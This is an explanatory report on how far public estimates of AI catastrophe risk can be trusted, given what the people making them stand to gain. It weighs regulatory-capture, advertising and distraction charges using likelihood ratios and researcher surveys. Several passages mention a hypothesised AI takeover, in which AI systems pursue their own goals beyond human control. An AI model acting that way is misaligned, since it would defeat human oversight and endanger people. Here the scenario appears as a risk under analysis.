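# Credibility of public AI risk estimates when speakers gain from exaggerating or downplaying

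## Stated AI risk estimates and what makes one credible

People who build, fund, regulate or criticise advanced artificial intelligence often say in public how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. These stated estimates may be probabilities, such as a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, or verbal ratings, such as "the danger is grave" or "there is nothing to worry about". The probability is informally called p(doom), where "doom" means human extinction or a disaster the speaker considers comparable.

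Most of these speakers gain something if people believe them. A warning can make a company's product sound powerful or help bring in rules that suit the company, and a reassurance can prevent regulation altogether. The people who know most about the technology therefore usually have a stake in what others believe about it.

The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems act on human goals and values, publicly agreed. In a post reprinted in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within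 the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many readers took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had anticipated the marketing charge and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". The denial alone is weak evidence, because someone running a marketing stunt would say the same.

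### The estimates

Hubinger's figure was not unusual. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a higher one a year earlier, when an interviewer onstage in Washington asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hates (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave two in November 2026, the first in a Toronto lecture (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026) and the second in an interview published about a week later (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning neural network pioneer, repeated his figure to the *Guardian* in October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026).

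The people who dismiss the danger rarely give a number. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports only that LeCun says he isn't worried. According to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Ted Cruz and JD Vance, both US senators at the time, had by late 2024 made versions of the argument that technology executives stoke fear of extinction for gain. That argument is about the motives of the people giving the warning and doesn't address how large the danger is.

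| Speaker | Stated estimate | Outcome | Time span | Material interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Runs Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% (September 2026) | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Leads a research team at Anthropic | Maxwell |
| Paul Christiano, lecture | "Something like a coin flip" if development stays as fast as possible (November 2026) | AI takeover | Three years | Sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Wells |
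| Paul Christiano, interview | Nearer 10% than 1% (November 2026) | AI takeover | One year | As above | Patel |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (October 2026) | Human extinction | Coming decades | Left Google in 2023; his public standing now rests partly on his warnings | 字母榜 |
| Yann LeCun | No figure; not worried (October 2026) | Existential danger in general | None given | Runs a $3 billion AI company | Alexander |
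| Ted Cruz and JD Vance | No figure; the fear serves the companies (late 2024) | Extinction | None given | Political support rather than sales | Obsolete |

These numbers aren't directly comparable because the speakers are answering different questions. Hubinger's is the probability that everyone dies. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that a person who tried to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, which falls short of extinction. Amodei's answer is vaguer. Asked about the destruction of humanity, he gave a 25% chance of things going very badly and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". Those add up to 100%, with no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably giving a rough split between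 good and bad outcomes rather than a probability of extinction.

The time spans matter just as much. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas Christiano's 10% is for a single year. Two people who both say "10%" can therefore differ by a factor of ten in the yearly rate, as well as in what they think will happen. Christiano's coin flip over three years would take about 21% a year, while a steady 10% a year makes only 27% over the same period, but the coin flip assumes that development continues at full speed. For that case, he told Patel that the one-year risk was "significantly more than" 10%, and he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay further out.

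In most of the estimates, the probability likewise depends on what people do, whether or not the speaker says so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can change the odds. This is reasonable, but it makes the estimates hard to check. If governments react to a warning and nothing terrible follows, the person who gave it can say it worked, while critics can say it was wrong.

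And some of the numbers are barely estimates. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton's answer, as 字母榜 reports it, was that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and he compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. A month earlier he had told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable figure but that nobody knew how to work out a proper one, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). In that interview he spoke of a window of perhaps ten years or less, where the October figure covers decades. (The same article credits Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, which shows how quickly such a number comes loose from the person who gave it.)

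Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people in Hubinger's position should stop giving percentages, because most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team will assume it is an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right about the missing record, but that doesn't make a number worse than an adjective. Hinton also told the BBC that it would be silly to say only 1%, which is specific enough for a listener to dispute, while "serious" is not. It makes sense to read these figures as orders of magnitude and to ask what outcome, period and assumptions go with them.

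### The audiences

A stated estimate has at least five audiences, and each could do something different if it believed the speaker.

Members of the public can vote, boycott products and fight new data centres. Axios noted that many Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before extinction became part of the conversation. Regulators and lawmakers can license the technology, slow it or ban it. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Hinton spoke at an AI briefing for senators on 16 September, according to a photograph caption in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026).

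Investors can pay more for a company's shares because its technology sounds powerful, or less because a disaster or a ban could ruin the business. Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion market while preparing its listing, and the technology critic Dave Karpf sets this beside Amodei's calls for caution in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Rival companies can slow down with the speaker or hurry to get ahead. When Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, but their responses so far commit them to nothing. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that he did not say where anyone stands.

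Foreign governments perhaps have the widest choice. They can negotiate, as Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, proposed after Hubinger's post when he called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Hinton expects governments to cooperate eventually because none of them wants AI to replace people. But a government that believes a warning about superintelligence also has a reason to want superintelligence for itself. Christiano's argument for pausing work on training algorithms is largely about this. He says the companies' security is too weak to stop theft, so an adversary could take the models or the methods and race ahead while the companies slowed down.

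A public statement reaches all five audiences at once. This makes the speaker's motive harder to judge, because a statement that pleases investors may alarm senators, and the speaker faces both reactions.

### Credibility as a likelihood ratio

Credibility is the degree to which a statement should change a reasonable listener's belief, given the speaker's interests. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the statement is if the speaker believes the claim than if the speaker does not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how to apply it. The listener takes the odds that the speaker is a believer and multiplies them by the ratio:

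$$\frac{P(\text{believer}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{non-believer}\mid\text{warning})}=\frac{P(\text{believer})}{P(\text{non-believer})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{believer})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{non-believer})}$$

Suppose the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe. An executive who believed the warning would issue it with probability 0.9, since lawyers or investors might sometimes prevent it. An executive who didn't believe it but saw an advantage in it would issue it with probability 0.6. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely to come from a believer as from a non-believer. A listener who started at 50% that the executive is a believer should move to 60%, because 100 believers and 100 non-believers would issue 150 warnings, 90 of them from believers.

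A warning that the end of the world may be near moves the listener by only ten percentage points because non-believers would also give it with probability 0.6. If non-believers had no motive to warn and did so only one time in ten, the ratio would be 9 and the listener would end at 90%. If their motive were so strong that they warned as often as believers, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would stay at 50%.

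A motive to exaggerate weakens a warning as evidence but does not make it evidence of the opposite. The listener would end below 50% only if non-believers warned more often than believers, and showing that a company profits from fear does not establish that. A listener can also learn more from silence than from a warning. With the same numbers, a believer stays silent with probability 0.1 and a non-believer with probability 0.4, so an executive's silence brings the listener from 50% down to 20%. Obsolete similarly argues that ignoring executives with a stake in the answer is a good instinct, but that one can still learn from what they leave unsaid and from how their statements change over the years.

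Nobody has measured the 0.9 or the 0.6, and both will differ between speakers. Most of the disagreement over whether AI leaders are honest is about the 0.6.

### Sincerity and accuracy

All of this concerns what the speaker believes. Sincerity means saying what one believes, and accuracy means believing what is true. A speaker can have either without the other, and even someone who deliberately exaggerates a danger may turn out to be right.

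Two days after Coxon's resignation, Dave Karpf argued in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) that what AI company staff say is "not just marketing hype" only in the sense that they believe it, and that their belief gives nobody else a reason to share it. He attributes the belief to social influence. By his account, nearly everyone who works on AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

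Suppose the listener thinks there is a 40% chance that the danger is real if this executive believes in it, and a 20% chance if the executive does not. The warning raises the chance that the executive is sincere from 50% to 60%, which raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 30% to 32%. Even perfect proof of sincerity would raise it only to 40%. If Karpf is right that the belief comes from the speaker's friends and owes nothing to evidence, the 40% and the 20% should be the same number, and proof of sincerity should not change the listener's estimate.

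He probably goes too far. Hinton did not get his views from an online forum, and Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, so it is hard to attribute the concern to one subculture. The survey doesn't show that the researchers' estimates are accurate, since Gold's point about the missing record applies to them too.

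Speakers can also be insincere by understating the risk. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, some stated estimates are lower than what the speakers believe, even at companies that critics accuse of hype. Amodei made a broader accusation in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, saying "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. LeCun, by contrast, is one of the most vocal in saying that AI companies spread fear to capture their regulators.

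The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If an unworried executive would say "there is nothing to fear" with probability 0.9, and a worried one with a product to protect would say it with probability 0.6, hearing it again moves the listener from 50% to 60%, this time in the belief that the executive is unworried. Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that when a new catastrophe appears in the news, he cannot tell whether it is real or whether a share sale is on the way.

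## The charge that AI leaders exaggerate the danger

Jones's suspicion about share sales is one of several accusations that critics tend to conflate. All of them hold that AI executives overstate the danger because they benefit from doing so, but they differ about the benefit. Lawmakers might pass rules that keep competitors out. Customers and investors might conclude that anything so dangerous must be very powerful. Or worry about extinction might distract the public from deepfakes, discrimination and surveillance, which would give the executives more time. Alexander lists the same three stories and calls all of them "clearly false". They need separate tests, because evidence against one may not count against the others.

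### Who makes the charge

The claim that AI leaders exaggerate the danger to influence lawmakers spread rapidly in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now invests in AI startups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify. He said they were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would damage it. In the same week LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture the regulation of their own industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

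Sacks has kept this up. After Coxon resigned, Sacks called the alarm a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The worry extends beyond the American right. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026), who writes for a left-leaning magazine, supports regulation and thinks Trump is a fool for opposing it, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

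In October 2026, Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argued that warnings of AI's danger advertise its power. Altman, too, has spoken of "fear-based marketing". The argument that these warnings are a distraction comes mostly from people who study the harms AI already does. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making in Europe, made it in April 2026. In September, Shendruk (2026) wrote in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that p(doom) has no data behind it and draws attention away from what is really going on.

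Several of the accusers also have something to gain. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun attacked companies that sold theirs, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists LeCun's 2023 remarks among accusations of regulatory capture that seem to serve the accuser. Such a motive makes an accusation less credible but doesn't make it false, and the same is true of warnings about AI.

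### How a rule becomes a moat

A regulatory moat is a set of rules that protects established companies because newcomers find them harder to meet. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. The state can keep newcomers out of a market or restrict substitutes for a company's product, which the company can't do alone. Stigler argued that voters let this happen because the gains go to a few while the losses are spread over many. If a rule brings one company $100 million and costs 100 million consumers a dollar each, the company will hire lobbyists and few consumers will object.

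In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how two groups can support the same law for different reasons. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal shops for a day. A politician could please the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, with the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. But Yandle's Baptists are sincere, and an executive who fears AI and owns a large part of an AI company belongs to both groups.

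Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a burden it also bears if, roughly, the burden raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost per unit. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, whereas a company with $50 million pays 20%, which could easily exceed its profit. If some small companies close or raise their prices, and the large one can then charge 1% more without losing customers, it collects an extra $100 million in return for its $10 million.

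Applied to AI warnings, the argument has three premises:

1. The company gains from the rules that its warnings help to bring about.
2. Those rules hurt its rivals more than they hurt the company.
3. The company would not give the warning without that gain.

A critic can read the rules to check whether they benefit the speaker and harm rivals. Neither effect shows that anyone is exaggerating, because a sincere warning could lead to the same law. The charge of exaggeration depends on the claim that the warnings would stop if the speaker no longer gained from them, and critics usually don't argue for that claim.

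### The moat in actual rules

Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws. The obvious one to check is California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed shortly before it became law in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which takes hardware that few companies have. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments. Here is what the law requires of four imaginary companies, using the invented $10 million as the cost of the full set of duties.

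| Company | Operations used in training | Yearly revenue | Duties under SB 53 | Full cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small startup | Below 10²⁶ | $50 million | None of the frontier duties | Does not apply |
| Newcomer with rich backers | Above 10²⁶ | $50 million | Basic facts about each new model; reports of critical safety incidents | Does not apply |
| Rising challenger | Above 10²⁶ | $600 million | The full set | 1.7% |
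| Established leader | Above 10²⁶ | $10 billion | The full set | 0.1% |

The startup with the 20% burden is no longer in the comparison, so this law was an odd choice for Anthropic to endorse if it wanted to crush small competitors. The rising challenger bears about seventeen times the leader's burden as a share of revenue, and it is the kind of rival a leader would most want to slow down. But a company that trains models on this scale spends so much on computing that $10 million would hardly affect whether it competes.

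The threshold itself could also create a moat. In October 2026 Sacks wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier, a tenth of California's figure. His post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks granted that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. He has a point, because if the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today will cost $10 million in six years, and a fixed threshold will catch smaller companies. Without an exemption for low revenue, such a law could become the burden in the $10 million example. That is a good reason to index the threshold or add an exemption, whatever Anthropic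 believes about extinction.

Open models probably give the critics a better case. In July 2026 Sacks objected to labelling Chinese open models as tainted by the theft of intellectual property. He named two American startups that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, Thinking Machines and Cursor, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", as ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports. A free model is a close substitute for a paid one, and restricting substitutes is one of the favours on Stigler's list. But this dispute was about stolen technology, so even if Sacks is right about the motive, that is little evidence about whether Amodei inflates the chance of catastrophe.

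Amodei's newest proposals go well beyond SB 53. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) lists compulsory risk assessments, government-mandated tests, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a power to stop a company from developing a new model or using it internally. One answer to the article's question of who would benefit is any company that already meets the standards the regulator picks, because its competitors would have to pay to catch up. A general slowdown might also preserve the companies' current ranking. But the power to stop a model would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A company seeking only protection from competitors would more likely ask for rules it could always satisfy.

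None of this requires anyone to be lying. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and more consolidated. If he is right, sincere fear can also protect established companies from competition, and lawmakers should watch for that even if every executive believes their own warnings.

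### What policy experts said about capture

Wei and colleagues investigated how capture might work in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and a few were in Britain or the European Union. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They asked what the companies wanted from policy and showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence it.

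They defined capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This is broader than Stigler's account because it includes companies successfully lobbying for no rules at all. Most interviewees worried about capture that leads to weak rules, exemptions for particular companies, or no regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One said that moats were not yet a goal, because developers had not successfully commercialised their products. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

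One interviewee outside that group described how regulation could give some large companies an advantage over others. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up and it avoids new spending. This fits the current proposals better than the argument about startups, since Anthropic already employs large safety teams and some of its rivals have much smaller ones.

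The study is weak evidence about 2026. The sample was small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and interviewees can only report their impressions of what companies want. The remark about commercial success is also out of date now that Anthropic is preparing its listing. But the study suggests that in early 2024, a few months after Ng and LeCun made the moat story famous, people who worked on AI policy mostly feared the opposite problem. Most of them did not think capture had already happened.

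### Danger as advertising

Serazio's version of the charge requires the fewest assumptions. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. A technology that powerful could presumably also handle office email. He says the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", and that a message can be both alarmist and advertising.

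Serazio's own research makes it less convincing that warnings about AI are a form of marketing. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI helping to run a book club or write a child's fan letter. When AI companies pay for advertising, they seem to want the product to look useful and harmless. Serazio could answer that the commercials are meant to reassure people about a technology that the warnings make look powerful. That is possible, but a theory that counts both frightening and soothing messages as marketing is hard to test.

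One can at least check whether the leaders oversell what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic. Todd says they were off by only a little, but what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen, and the upper end of that range is three times as long as promised. Even so, their claims about how powerful AI would become, which the warnings are supposedly meant to promote, have been roughly right. Todd didn't assess predictions about whether powerful systems will also be dangerous, which is a separate question.

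David Krueger, who was an AI researcher before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, acknowledged to Canadian parliamentarians that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype up a product. But he called the idea that the extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

### Danger as distraction

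Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives point to enormous future harms so that present ones look small. He says this differs from the tactic that other industries copied from tobacco. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks the new tactic worked on the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2023. Before then, official documents about AI risk dealt with problems such as discrimination and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a public statement about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, he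 says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The order of events fits his theory, but he offers no evidence that the extinction talk caused the weakening, which ordinary lobbying would also explain. He also credits the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the statement that von der Leyen repeated. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published it as the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, presents it as the work of a broad coalition of experts, and Hinton and Bengio also signed. The finished Act put extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which would be a strange result if the extinction talk was a distraction.

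The tobacco comparison can also weaken Kayser-Bril's argument. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers and never tried the AI companies' trick of stressing them. If producers of dangerous things almost always minimise the danger, the usual commercial motives don't explain why a producer would stress it. This could be a clever new strategy, but it could also mean that some AI leaders are worried.

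The distraction works only if fear of extinction displaces other fears. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. AI researchers also seem to worry about both. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), more than half thought that substantial or extreme concern was justified about each of six scenarios, including misinformation and inequality, and many of the same people gave extinction a serious probability.

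This doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, which has time for only some hearings. In 15 of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study, interviewees named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence. But companies can steer attention without mentioning extinction. One AI ethics researcher in the study gave the example of text and image generation crowding out discussion of military use, policing and surveillance.

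### Whether they would warn anyway

All three stories depend on some version of the claim that the warnings would stop if the speakers no longer gained from them. In terms of likelihood ratios, this is a claim about how often someone who doesn't believe in the danger would warn of it anyway. We can learn about this by looking at people who don't gain from warning, or at periods when warning brought no gain.

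In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of official approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Refusing would be weak evidence that the companies never believed their warnings, because a company that does believe them could also refuse if it thinks its rivals will carry on. It may then expect stopping alone to reduce the danger very little. Comparisons between speakers are more informative.

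Alexander's best evidence is about Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to deal with the danger of superintelligence, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about it for years. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that its safety team consisted of himself and Christiano. He also said he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president kept asking how they would raise more money and win. The 2026 appeal to pace the frontier is recognisably the same idea, so it is hard to argue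 that Amodei invented it for the stock market listing.

Amodei's 2013 warning is stronger evidence of what he believes than his new ones. On the earlier figures, a believer warns with probability 0.9 and a non-believer with nothing to gain warns with probability 0.1, so a listener who started at 50% should be 90% confident that Amodei believed the warning in 2013. If there is a 20% chance that a believer has since lost the belief and a 20% chance that a non-believer has acquired it, the listener should be 74% confident that Amodei believes it now, before reading anything he wrote this year. A new warning raises that only to 81%, because a non-believer with a company to promote would give one with probability 0.6.

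The transcript doesn't show that the estimate is as old as the concern. Someone could have been sincerely worried in 2013, privately put the risk at 5%, and inflated it to 25% on a stage in 2025. Testing that would require private estimates from before the company existed. So a history of concern is better evidence that leaders didn't invent their worry than that they don't exaggerate the danger.

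If company interests produced the warnings, people without those interests should be less worried. Alexander argues that they aren't, citing mainly the 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers. Over half of them put the risk at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

The survey is part of a series that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, using nearly the same methods each time. She describes the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered. In the invitation, the team described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and they paid respondents to reduce the chance that only people with strong opinions would reply. Each respondent got one of three versions of the main extinction question, chosen at random,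 and a similar question about extremely bad outcomes.

In one version, the team asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% when the question covered only the next hundred years. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so "over half" in 2024 is at most a modest rise.

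Researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5% in Grace's survey. They had no customers to win by giving a high answer. People who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of at least 5%, which makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers answering in greater numbers. By contrast, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question before the discussion began.

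These numbers call for some caution because small changes in wording can shift experts' answers substantially, at least on questions about when AI will reach certain milestones (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). A median of 5% is also imprecise, since people answer in round numbers, and two groups with the same median could still differ a good deal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with the ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading more might make them worry, or people who were already worried might have chosen to read more. This finding is compatible with Grace's result if familiarity moves the high answers more than the median.

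Academics aren't as far outside the industry as Alexander suggests, either. In 10 of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts named academia as a channel of industry influence, through funding, collaborations and access to computing. Academics also gain something if the public thinks their field matters enormously. These incentives are much weaker than those of a founder who owns shares.

Newer surveys point in the same direction, although they don't repeat the question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey from November in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, which someone could hold because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with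 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, reports that the field remains divided over the risks and timing of AI that improves itself.

Individual estimates allow a cruder comparison. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects them, partly from Wikipedia and a campaign group. It lists Amodei at 10–25% and Elon Musk at 10–30%, while Yudkowsky is above 95% and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is at 99.9%. Bengio, at 20%, is within both executives' ranges, and LeCun is below 0.01%. People become famous for extreme estimates, so the list does not show typical opinion. But if running an AI company led people to state higher numbers, the company heads would probably not be so far below the most outspoken outsiders.

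Someone who leaves an AI company loses much of the reason to promote it. Alexander points to Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 at some financial risk and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Hinton left Google in 2023 and at first gave a range of 10% to 50%. Alexander counts him among the experts with no company ties, but Hinton had only just left Google. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before moving to Britain's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he writes of "about a 50% chance we all die".

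Employees who stay at AI companies tend to sound milder than those who leave. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, matching Hubinger's figure, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but their statement does not mention extinction. If employers rewarded exaggeration, their staff should sound more alarmed than the people who left, but in this small sample they sound less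 alarmed. This fits Coxon's remark that insiders tone themselves down for the press.

Selection explains part of the difference, since the most worried people are the most likely to quit. Leavers also acquire new incentives. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI and therefore needs the public to be concerned. Some leavers later return. Alexander presents Christiano as someone who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, but Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he still spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term.

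### How much Alexander's defence proves

Alexander also argues that these corporate plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". That is plausible for the moat theory, since Amodei is asking for a power to stop his own company's models. The argument is weaker against Serazio's version of the charge, which doesn't require a plot.

A more serious difficulty is that his witnesses know one another. The 2013 transcript shows Amodei worrying early, but also working out his views in conversation with Yudkowsky. In 2017 he and Christiano made up OpenAI's entire safety team, and they had written a paper together. Someone who counts Amodei, Yudkowsky and Christiano as three separate warnings is probably counting some of the same reasoning more than once. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. Three experts who become alarmed independently multiply a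 listener's odds that the danger is real by eight. If two of them adopted the first one's view, the three together only double those odds.

Karpf's complaint about the Rationalists rests on this kind of dependence. It also applies to researchers who quit AI companies, because they keep the same friends. It applies much less to the survey, where most respondents had no particular interest in the subject. The survey therefore supports the moderate claim that many AI researchers consider a catastrophe reasonably possible, but it gives little support to the far higher figures from Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky.

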